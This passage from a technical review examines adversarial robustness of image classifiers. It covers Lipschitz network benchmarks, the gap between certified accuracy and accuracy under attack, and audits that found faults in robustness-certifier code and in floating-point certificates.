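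$$G_{adv}\le G_{std}+\epsilon_t+R+\frac Ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in I_k}\max_{j\in I_k}\big\|\big(f(x_i')-f(x_j')\big)-\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $x_i'$ is the adversarial version of training image $x_i$, f is the network's output, and $I_k$ lists the training images in cell k. The term $\epsilon_t$ depends on how much the loss varies within cells, and R collects the sampling errors. The last term measures how much the attack changes the differences between images in the same cell, which appears to be why preserving those differences would help.

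#### The constant L

The difficulty is in how the proof defines the constant L. The proof first derives a bound that contains changes in loss differences, then defines L as the sum of those changes divided by the sum of squared feature changes in the last term. Multiplying L by the feature term therefore gives back the original loss term. If training halves the feature term but leaves the losses unchanged, L doubles and the bound stays the same.

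The theorem would need a value of L fixed in advance, which a Lipschitz loss does not provide. Suppose the network outputs a single score t for the correct class, with loss max(0, 1 − t), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Two images in one cell have scores of 2 and 1, so both losses are 0. An attack lowers both scores by 1. The scores still differ by 1, so the feature term is zero, but the losses are now 0 and 1, which no finite L can account for.

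The choice of cells causes another problem. If they are so small that none contains more than one training image, there are no pairs to compare, so the feature term vanishes whatever the training method. The sampling error R also becomes very large. Halving every axis of the CIFAR-10 cube, for example, gives 2^3072 cells. With one training image in each occupied cell, R is more than 46 times the largest expected adversarial loss in the empty cells. Larger cells reduce R, but the loss can then vary much more within each cell.

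The printed theorem also doesn't match its proof. The theorem defines $\epsilon_t$ as the variation in loss for adversarial examples minus the variation for unperturbed images, but the last lines of the proof add the two. The subtraction isn't justified, because it requires a lower bound on the variation being subtracted, and the robustness assumption gives only an upper bound on each variation.

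#### No certificate for any input

Even with a valid constant, the theorem would not certify any individual image, because it contains no margin and no bound on how far an attack can move that image's features. It compares average losses on adversarial examples from a given distribution, so a different attack could produce worse ones.

The feature term can also be zero for a classifier with no robustness. Suppose a single feature is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, the head outputs its sign, and an attack swaps the two values. After the attack, all cats still have the same feature value, and so do all dogs, so the feature term is zero if each cell contains one class. The gap is also zero, because the classifier is wrong on every attacked image in both the training and test sets.

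Separately from the theorem, Zhang, Qian and colleagues report experimental results in their abstract. Against 20-step PGD, they improve on baseline adversarial training by around 20% on CIFAR-10, 15% on CIFAR-100 and 29% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The abstract does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. The paper cites AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but these gains were measured only with PGD. PGD could be succeeding less often because the network is more robust or because the penalty makes the gradients less useful to the attack.

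#### A similar penalty under AutoAttack

Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a related penalty with both kinds of attack. For each batch of images, their method computes the cosine similarity between the features of every pair, giving one table of similarities, $M$, for the original images and another, $M'$, for their adversarial versions. The penalty is the average of $e^{|M'_{ij}-M_{ij}|}$, which is smallest when the attack leaves every similarity unchanged.

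They trained ResNet-18 networks with and without the penalty and attacked them with l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best version of each network saved during training.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.30 | 49.99 | 46.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial + penalty | 82.44 | 50.99 | 47.55 |
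| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 81.86 | 51.99 | 48.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES + penalty | 82.43 | 52.82 | 49.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 57.05 | 24.62 | 22.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial + penalty | 55.71 | 27.05 | 23.65 |

The penalty helped in every comparison, but the gains under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 were only 0.78 points over adversarial training and 1.09 over TRADES. On CIFAR-100 with adversarial training, the gain was 2.43 points under PGD and about half that, 1.26 points, under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test. This drop is a reason to wait for AutoAttack results before accepting the gains of 15% to 29% reported by Zhang, Qian and colleagues, although their method is different and its gains may not shrink in the same way.

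Liu and colleagues also measured how closely the change in similarities tracked the loss of accuracy across batches. The correlations were 0.49 for adversarial training, 0.37 for TRADES and 0.43 for a third method. Even at 0.49, the change in similarities accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in lost accuracy. The correlations may be this weak partly because similarities between images do not determine predictions. In the cats and dogs example, the swap leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so the penalty is at its minimum while every prediction is wrong. Only the classification loss on adversarial examples penalises such a swap.

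### How much data a robust classifier needs

Feature penalties would matter less if the main obstacle were a shortage of training images. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) prove that for some distributions, a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learners average below 51% robust accuracy unless they have an unrealistically large training set.

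A simple example shows how this is possible. Each input consists of 30 large numbers, all 1 or −1, and one small number, 0.1 or −0.1. The sign of the small number always matches the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the 30 large numbers, as if chosen by a coin toss for each of the 2^30 patterns. With an l2 budget of 0.1, an attacker can set the small number to zero but can't change the sign of any large one. A classifier that applies the whole function to the signs of the large numbers is therefore perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

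When there is no attack, a learner can reach 100% accuracy after a few examples by reading the small number. Under attack, it has to predict the label from the pattern of large numbers, and its prediction for a pattern that was not in the training set is only a guess. If the training set covers a share q of the patterns, robust accuracy averaged over all possible functions is at most 50% + q/2. Getting above 51% therefore requires more than 2% of the patterns, or about 21 million examples. Each additional large number doubles the number of examples needed.

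The example also shows that stable features do not guarantee generalisation. The attack cannot change the output of a feature map that gives the signs of the 30 large numbers, and some head on those features is perfect. The learner still fails on new data, and more stable features would not help, because the training set does not determine how the head should treat sign patterns absent from it.

Photographs are far more regular than this, since similar images usually have the same label. Prach and Lampert therefore also varied the amount of training data for real images. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by about 5% each time the training set doubled. Because this accuracy is certified, the trend is stronger evidence than a similar trend in accuracy under PGD.

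If each doubling of the training set continued to add five percentage points, raising certified accuracy from 62% to 92% would take six doublings, from 50,000 images to 3.2 million. The extrapolation is rough because a straight-line trend must flatten before it reaches 100%. Generated images can enlarge the training set, but their effect depends on how well they represent real ones.

Prach and Lampert also found that some directions in which the data vary very little help an ordinary classifier generalise, but a robust classifier cannot use them. This fits the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. Because a robust classifier has less of the information in each image to work with, it can need more training images.

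### Certificates in a new domain

If a network has learned the wrong cues, more data from the same source does not help it with images from a different source. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in fields may rely on the grass and fail on a cow on a beach. Qiao, Yin and colleagues address this problem with GLEAN, a method introduced in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (AAAI 2025). GLEAN tries to separate features that determine the label, which they call causal factors, from features that merely tend to occur with it, and then builds its certificates on the causal factors.

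In the reported tests on domains with distribution shifts, the method achieved better certified robustness than earlier certified defences. A single test set can't show whether certified accuracy falls in a new domain, which can happen even though the certificate for each image remains valid.

The certificate does not prove that a factor is causal. If the network uses the grass as a causal factor, the certificate can guarantee that a small perturbation will not change the prediction, but the prediction for the cow on the beach can still be wrong. The evidence that GLEAN has found better features is its accuracy on the new domains, and it applies only to the domains tested.

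## Benchmark measurements: certified accuracy against accuracy under attack

Most of the training experiments measured accuracy under attack, but benchmarks for Lipschitz networks usually report certified accuracy, most often in l2 at budgets of 36/255 (0.141), 72/255 (0.282) and 108/255 (0.424). The two scores can differ greatly, even for the same network.

### Certified accuracy in l2

In January 2026, Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt, their convolution-free 1-Lipschitz network, with earlier designs. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for networks trained without extra images. The Cayley, AOL, SLL and BRONet networks are named after the layers they use, and LiResNet is an earlier residual network.

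| Network | Parameters (millions) | No attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL Large | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
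| LipNeXt, large | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

No network is best at every budget. The large LipNeXt has the highest accuracy without an attack and the highest certified accuracy at 36/255, but AOL's certified accuracy is 5.7 points higher at 108/255. AOL classifies fewer images correctly, but 68% of those have a certified radius of at least 108/255, compared with 51% for the large LipNeXt. SLL also beats both LipNeXt networks at that budget, although Hu and colleagues mention only AOL as an exception. Brau and colleagues decline to rank Lipschitz designs by performance, partly because the best choice depends on the target radius.

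Part of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size. The small version has about as many parameters as BRONet, and its certified accuracy is 0.6, 2.0 and 3.4 points higher at the three budgets. Hu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the 0.6-point difference may be due to chance.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters has 57.0% accuracy without an attack and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A network of the same size, trained separately for a radius of 1, has 41.0% accuracy without an attack, 16 points lower, and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. The previous best certified accuracy at that radius in the same comparison was 14.2%, from a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, so the gain of 8.2 points reflects a difference in size as well as design.

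In July 2026, Chiron and colleagues reported certified accuracy of up to 63.06% at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 in their main comparison. This does not exceed the figures above, though they were also aiming for well-calibrated confidence scores.

### The gap within one network

Hu and colleagues report no accuracy under attack, so their tables do not show how many uncertified images are vulnerable. Finding out requires both scores for the same network at the same budget. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) lists both for CPL XL, a network with residual layers similar to SLL's. On CIFAR-10, CPL XL has 78.5% accuracy without an attack, 71.3% under AutoAttack at 36/255, and 64.4% certified accuracy at the same budget.

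Out of every 1,000 test images, CPL XL misclassifies 215 without an attack. AutoAttack changes the prediction on another 72, and 644 have certificates. The remaining 69 have no certificate, but AutoAttack did not break them. True robust accuracy on the test set is therefore between 64.4% and 71.3%. AutoAttack breaks about half of the correctly classified images that have no certificate, so weakness in the proof cannot explain the whole drop from 78.5% clean accuracy to 64.4% certified accuracy.

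A complete verifier could settle the other 69 images by finding a proof of robustness or a harmful perturbation for each. However, Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which rules out real-time use on networks of a useful size.

#### Three sources of the gap

Suppose a correctly classified image has margin M and its true distance to the decision boundary is d. Let L be the network's true Lipschitz constant and L̂ the upper bound used in the certificate, so the certified radius is r = M/(√2 L̂). If the shortest harmful perturbation that an attack finds has length a, then

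$$\frac ar=\frac{\hat L}{L}\times\frac{\sqrt2\,L}{M/d}\times\frac ad.$$

The ratio L̂/L measures how loose the Lipschitz bound is. M/d is the average rate at which the margin falls on the way to the nearest boundary point. The middle ratio compares the highest rate L allows with this average rate. The last ratio, a/d, is above 1 if the attack misses the shortest harmful perturbation.

For example, let M = 0.3, L = 1 and L̂ = 1.2. If the margin falls at an average rate of 0.7, the boundary is 0.43 away, but the certified radius is only 0.18. At a budget of 72/255 (about 0.28), the image is therefore robust but not certified. Using the exact L would raise the radius only to 0.21, so the image lacks a certificate mainly because the margin falls more slowly than the Lipschitz bound allows. If the attack finds no harmful perturbation shorter than 0.45, it fails at a budget of 0.44 even though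 one exists within that budget.

An image adds to the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack only if the perturbation budget lies between the image's certified radius and the size of the smallest successful perturbation the attack finds. The same network can therefore have a small gap at one budget and a large one at another.

#### Loose bounds

The certified radius can depend heavily on how the Lipschitz bound is calculated. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, better bounds made the mean certified radius 6.14 times as large. That factor reflects more than L̂/L, because the improved bounds apply only near each input and can be lower than the exact global constant L.

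Certified accuracy can also differ greatly between networks with similar ordinary accuracy. In Menon and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, CertViT, a transformer whose attention uses l2 distances, has 75.1% accuracy without an attack and 33.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A small convolutional network with Cayley layers has 75.3% accuracy without an attack and 59.2% certified accuracy. A loose bound on the attention layers may explain much of the 26-point gap in certified accuracy, but without attack results we can't tell how much of the gap reflects real vulnerability.

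#### Shallow slopes

Chiron and colleagues trained the same type of network with different Lipschitz bounds. They ran AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5 but computed certified accuracy at 36/255, so the two scores do not bracket a single value. They do limit the possible gap at 36/255. Accuracy under attack at 36/255 can't exceed accuracy without an attack, and it should be at least as high as accuracy under attack at 0.5, because the smaller budget gives the attacker fewer options. Subtracting certified accuracy from these two limits gives the following ranges, in percentage points:

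| Lipschitz bound | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Smallest possible gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.89 | 0 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 62.12 | 0 | 16.1 |
| 16 | 47.20 | 0 | 38.3 |
| 32 | 30.83 | 11.1 | 55.9 |
| 128 | 0.77 | 32.0 | 87.8 |

With a bound of 1, the certificates cover almost every input the network classifies correctly, but with a bound of 128, certified accuracy is at least 32 percentage points lower than accuracy under attack.

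The margin needed to certify a given radius grows in proportion to the Lipschitz bound. At a radius of 36/255, it is 0.20 for a bound of 1 and 25.6 for a bound of 128. Cross-entropy training does little to produce margins that large, since with two classes a margin of 10 already means 99.995% confidence. Suppose an image has a margin of 10 and lies 0.5 from the decision boundary. The margin falls by an average of 20 per unit of distance to the boundary, while a Lipschitz bound of 128 allows it to fall by 181. The certified radius is therefore only 0.055, about a ninth of the true distance.

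These measurements don't show how much of the gap comes from shallow slopes and how much from a loose product bound, because nobody knows the networks' exact Lipschitz constants. Adversarial examples that the attack missed may also contribute, but they are unlikely to explain why the gap is so much larger for a bound of 128 than for a bound of 1.

The same pattern appears in image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports an experiment on pet photographs that used three attacks and kept the most harmful result for each image. The gap between certified and empirical accuracy seemed to grow with the budget. The paper gives three reasons. Its bounds are tight for small budgets, but large budgets require networks that are more robust and less accurate. The worst output changes the certificate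 allows for also become harder to achieve. Finally, the attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Randomised smoothing has a similar gap. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares the standard certified radius with one that also uses the network's Lipschitz continuity. Accuracy computed with the adjusted radius was closer to accuracy under PGD, which suggests that part of the gap comes from ignoring Lipschitz continuity. But the adjustment relies on estimates of local Lipschitz constants, so the higher figure is approximate, not certified. The paper also acknowledges that the attack should ideally target the smoothed classifier directly.

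### Choosing the Lipschitz constant by calibration

Chiron and colleagues looked for a way to choose the Lipschitz bound without trying many values. Their method, LiST, uses calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network with a bound of 1 was underconfident by 23 percentage points on average, while the one with a bound of 128 was overconfident by 5.5.

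A standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a number T chosen on held-out images. Like any rescaling of the scores, this leaves the certified radius unchanged. LiST instead uses T to adjust the constraint during training. After each pass through the training data, it finds the best T on a held-out 10% of the images and replaces the bound L with L/T. This tightens the bound when the network is overconfident (T above 1) and loosens it when the network is underconfident.

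On CIFAR-10 the bound settled at about 34.7, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other. The average calibration error was 0.79%, lower than for any fixed bound tested. Accuracy was 86.59% without an attack and 43.29% under AutoAttack at 0.5. When Chiron and colleagues increased the loss function's offset to 3, which requires larger margins, accuracy without an attack fell to 76.93%, but accuracy under attack rose to 53.04% and certified accuracy at 36/255 reached 63.06%.

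The paper gives two figures for certified accuracy with no offset. The main comparison reports 34.52%, the mean of three runs with a standard deviation of 1.76 points, while a later table reports 25.78% for what appears to be the same setting. The later figure is about five standard deviations lower, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Good calibration does not imply high certified accuracy. When Chiron and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to 10,000, LiST settled on a tighter bound of 15.7. Ordinary accuracy fell from 86.89% to 77.36%, and accuracy under attack at 0.5 hardly changed (41.51% and 41.12%). But certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 25.78% to 37.58%, because the tighter bound made more of the network's robustness provable.

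### The gap between certified and adversarially trained networks

Comparing a Lipschitz network's certified accuracy with an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack mixes up how robust each network is with how much of the Lipschitz network's robustness a certificate can prove. Attacking both networks in the same way removes the certificate from the comparison.

Chiron and colleagues did this with AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, using versions of ResNet-18:

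| Training | No attack (%) | AutoAttack at 0.5 (%) | Correct predictions that survive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 86.99 | 61.88 | 71 |
| LiST with an offset of 3 | 76.93 | 53.04 | 69 |

The adversarially trained network is 8.8 percentage points more accurate under attack, but the two networks lose similar shares of their correct predictions. If the LiST network had kept 71% of its correct predictions, as the adversarially trained network did, it would have scored 54.7%. About seven of the 8.8 points therefore reflect the LiST network's lower accuracy without an attack.

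The Lipschitz constraint probably causes part of this loss, but the networks differ in other ways. The Lipschitz version uses orthogonal layers and replaces batch normalisation with a simpler centring step. It trained for about 2,200 passes through the data, while the other network trained for 200. Only the adversarially trained network saw attacked images during training. The comparison therefore gives a plausible estimate of the constraint's effect but does not isolate that effect.

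The difference is larger when the comparison uses certified accuracy. At 108/255, the highest certified accuracy in Hu and colleagues' comparison without extra images is AOL's 49.0%. The adversarially trained network should keep at least 61.88% at this smaller budget, so the total difference is at least about 13 points. Determining how much of it comes from the constraint and how much from the certificate would require attacking the AOL network at the same budget.

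Brau and colleagues cite a higher record, 74%, for empirical robustness on CIFAR-10, but they do not state its norm or budget. If the budget is the usual 8/255 in l-infinity, an image that is robust at that budget is guaranteed to be robust to l2 perturbations only up to length 0.031. The record therefore can't be compared with certified accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.424.

#### Does the constraint limit the margins?

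As Leino's theorem shows, a Lipschitz constraint does not prevent a function from having a robust decision boundary. Any cost must therefore come from the network's architecture, its training or the limited data. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, suggests that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every image a large margin. It rearranges the standard generalisation bound to show that, with probability 1 − δ, the average margin loss on n training images is at least

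$$P_e-2\,\mathfrak R_S-3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $P_e$ is the error rate on new data and $\mathfrak R_S$ is the Rademacher complexity of the loss. With an error rate of 18%, a complexity of 0.02, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the training loss can't be below about 12%. A network class with low complexity therefore can't have large margins on nearly all training images and still make many mistakes on new ones.

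However, the paper does not prove that the complexity is low. Its upper bound is L/τ times the average length of an image, where τ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. A CIFAR-10 image with every value equal to 0.5 has length 27.7, so for L = 1 and τ = 1 the bound is about 28. This adds no information, because the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5.

The experiments provide better evidence for a trade-off in robustness between images. On CIFAR-100, ordinary cross-entropy gave a median certified radius of 0.258 with a variance of 0.073. Adding a reward for a larger margin on every image raised the median to 0.275 but also the variance to 0.100. Logit annealing, which puts less weight on images that already have large margins, gave a median of 0.284 and a variance of 0.080. Rewarding margins that were already large therefore seems to have used capacity that could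 have helped other images.

### Larger networks and robust overfitting

Hu and colleagues report that making LipNeXt still larger without extra data kept improving its accuracy on unattacked images but reduced its certified accuracy. They call this robust overfitting, in which a network becomes less robust on new images as it fits the training images more closely. They attribute it to the dataset being small.

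In the CIFAR-10 table, certified accuracy at the larger perturbation budgets falls as LipNeXt grows. From the small model to the large one, ordinary accuracy rises by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 rises by 2.0, but certified accuracy falls by 0.4 points at 72/255 and by 2.6 at 108/255.

The size of the dataset can't be the whole explanation. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images, yet the same increase in network size improved certified accuracy there at all three budgets, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Another possible explanation is that the larger network favours ordinary accuracy over large radii on both the training and test images. Hu and colleagues do not report certified accuracy on the training images, which would show whether a gap had opened between the two sets.

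Results with extra training data support their explanation. With generated images added to the CIFAR-10 training set, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 88.2% to 92.7%. Certified accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.7% at 36/255 and from 54.9% to 55.8% at 108/255. The decline disappeared, although most of the newly correct predictions still had small radii.

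Scaling works better on larger datasets. Hu and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on 400 ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 1. With 32 layers, making each layer four times as wide raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The number of weights in a square matrix grows with the square of its width, so this took about 16 times as many parameters, and certified accuracy rose by about 1.8 points for each doubling of parameters.

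Extra depth helped less. With the width fixed at 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, then fell to 26.8% with 128. Among networks with one billion parameters, 32 layers gave the best result.

### Generated training images

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can provide many more training examples than the original datasets contain. The table shows how much results changed, in percentage points, when researchers added these images to the training set. The LipNeXt figures are for the version with 256 million parameters.

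| Network | Dataset | Images added | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 4 million | +5.6 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +12.0 |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 4 million | +3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 | +11.6 |
| BRONet | CIFAR-100 | 1 million | +7.3 | +8.9 | +8.6 | +6.9 |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-100 | 1 million | +4.7 | +7.1 | +6.6 | +5.3 |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 2 million | +3.0 | +3.1 | +2.4 | +2.0 |

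On CIFAR-10, the gains are greatest at the largest budget, so the extra images both correct wrong predictions and help the networks achieve larger margins on new images.

The choice of Lipschitz layer matters much less in these experiments. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* compares seven kinds of layer in the same overall architecture, with the same loss and generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Because of memory limits, the lowest-scoring network had only two layers of the kind being tested, while the highest-scoring one had 12, so the difference isn't due to the kind of layer alone.

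The gains are still smaller than expected from the earlier data-doubling trend. Adding 4 million images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 makes the training set 81 times as large, or 6.3 doublings. At five points per doubling, certified accuracy would rise by about 32 points, but the actual gains are 6 to 12 points. Generated images may be less informative than new photographs, and the trend must flatten as accuracy approaches its maximum.

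Some networks gain very little from generated images. Menon and colleagues' LipShiFT replaces a transformer's attention with shifts between image positions. Training it with three generated images for every real one raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.2% to 65.2% at 36/255. Its ordinary accuracy rose only from 71.8% to 73.6%, which suggests that a shortage of data was not its main limitation. Their method also reduces the Lipschitz bound to account for dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. This reduction is valid only if the final network scales down its outputs by the same factor.

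Adversarial training also benefits from generated images, but requires a great deal of computation. Training the network that set the 74% record took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Brau and colleagues cite a scaling law fitted in the same study, which predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90% and that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

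### Why a known Lipschitz constant does not close the generalisation gap

Adding generated images to the training set raises the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 from 43.3% to 54.9% at radius 108/255. The architecture and the Lipschitz bound of 1 are the same with or without the extra images, so they cannot explain the gain. It comes from the network giving the correct class a large margin on more new images.

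A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly the margin can change between two images, but new images are usually far from the training images. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of 0.3 on a training image of a cat. The prediction can't change within a distance of 0.21 from that image. If a new photograph of a cat is at a distance of 5, its margin could be lower by as much as 5√2, or about 7.1. The Lipschitz bound therefore allows a margin of −6.8 on the new photograph, in which case the network would confidently misclassify it and the wrong label would have a large certified radius.

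A network's margins on new images depend on which patterns it has learned, and the Lipschitz constraint allows many different ones. Béthune and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz network, for example, memorised random labels.

Chiron and colleagues make a stronger claim about LiST's final stage, which fixes the Lipschitz bound and returns the held-out images to the training set. They argue that this cannot harm generalisation, because a standard complexity bound shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n/(n+m)}$ when m images join the original n. With 45,000 and 5,000 images, the factor is 0.95. But the complexity bound is only an upper limit on the generalisation gap, which can grow while the bound falls. In their experiments, returning the images raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.34 points on CIFAR-10, 0.32 on CIFAR-100 and 0.58 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. These gains are encouraging,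 but all three are much smaller than the 1.76-point standard deviation between LiST runs on CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet figures come from single runs.

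## Audits of certificates and of attack-based scores

The theorem behind the certified accuracies in these benchmarks is about real numbers and requires L to be a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The programs that compute these accuracies usually work with rounded numbers and may contain mistakes. Since the certified radius is the margin divided by a multiple of L, underestimating L by 10% makes every radius about 11% too large. Errors also compound across layers. If a program underestimates the norm of each of 32 layers by 1%, the product is about 28% too low and the radii are about 38% too large. Some predictions may still be stable within these radii, because certificates usually understate the true distance to the decision boundary, but the program has not proved that they are.

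### Faults in the GloRo reference code

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the extra "not certified" class, counts GloRo's deterministic guarantee as an advantage over randomised smoothing. It notes that researchers typically evaluate smoothing with a false-certificate rate of around 0.1%. However, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in GloRo's reference code that can produce false certificates.

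To exploit the first fault, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer, which hardly affects the predictions or the Lipschitz constant. GloRo's code counted 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and certified at an l2 radius of 1.58. But the team found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set. True robust accuracy was therefore at most about 13%.

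The mistake was in a step meant to prevent division by zero. To estimate a layer's norm, the code repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrices, then rescales it to length 1 by dividing it by its length plus 10⁻⁹. The added 10⁻⁹ makes no practical difference when the length is near 1. But if a layer consists of a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the vector's length after one round is 10⁻¹⁰, and the division gives a length of 0.09 instead of 1. Further rounds shrink the vector again, so the estimated norm is too low.

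The second fault occurs when classes tie for the top score. The code has to compare the top class with every other class, but it mistakenly leaves out any class with the same score. If all the scores are equal, no classes remain to compare, and the code certifies the prediction at every radius, even though the input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

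The third fault comes from rounding in the certifier. For a network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code rounded the Lipschitz bound to zero and certified every output at every radius.

### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about code. They proved that whenever their program certifies a vector of scores at budget ε, the prediction is stable within ε for every input that produces those scores. The program uses the linear-head certificate, with the product of the earlier layers' norms as L. It calculates with exact fractions and rounds every square root up.

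On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the new program certified 95.74% of test images, and GloRo's code certified 95.76% on the same network. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, the difference was 0.30 percentage points. These networks came from GloRo training and nobody had tampered with their weights, so the faults made little difference. The faults matter more when a user downloads a network from someone who wants it to look robust. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

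Their program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that layers add). Computing the layer norms took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Even without the division mistake, GloRo's method would not guarantee an upper bound. It uses power iteration, which starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and estimates the norm of the matrix M as ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. This ratio is the factor by which M stretches one vector, so it can't exceed the norm, which is the largest such factor. Each round turns v towards the most stretched direction, and the estimate rises towards the norm from below.

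Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It sets A₀ = M and repeatedly computes $A_k=A_{k-1}^\top A_{k-1}$, which squares every singular value. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. Undoing the k squarings gives

$$\|M\|\le\|A_k\|_F^{1/2^k}.$$

Each squaring increases the largest singular value's share of the sum, so the bound tightens. The table compares the two methods on a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose true norm is 2. Power iteration starts from (0.1, 1).

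| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.189 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.777 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.982 | 2.000002 |

Stopping power iteration after two rounds would make the certified radius about 13% too large. If the iteration started from (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 1.

In a numerical comparison in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) found that Gram iteration converged in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. For a convolution that wraps around at the edges, they applied Gram iteration to the matrix for each spatial frequency and took the largest result.

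Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large for a computer to store, so the program divides the matrix by a scale factor each round. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) stresses that the program must undo this scaling at the end, or the result may no longer be an upper bound.

Gram iteration gives its loosest bound when all the singular values are equal, as in an orthogonal layer. For a width of 1,024, the bound starts at 32 and falls to 1.0008 after 12 rounds. Over 32 such layers the product is about 1.03, so the certified radii are less than 3% smaller than with the exact norms.

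### Rounding while the network runs

Tobler and colleagues' proof assumes the network computes with real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding in an actual network could make the verified program's certificates false. Certificates are usually conservative, so they might have held despite the rounding errors.

Murray ran the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in float32, the usual 32-bit number format, and found 30 pairs of inputs for each network that contradict a certificate. The radii were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, a search over images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values found no false certificates for these networks.

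An adversary who controls the weights can do more damage. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled its effect with biases in the output layer. Neither change affects the Lipschitz constant. But near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.30 is rounded to 1,000,000.3125. Such rounding errors remain after the output layer cancels the bias. The network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray's search refuted 24 of these. After similar changes to other networks, it refuted 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 (7.9% of those issued) on CIFAR-10.

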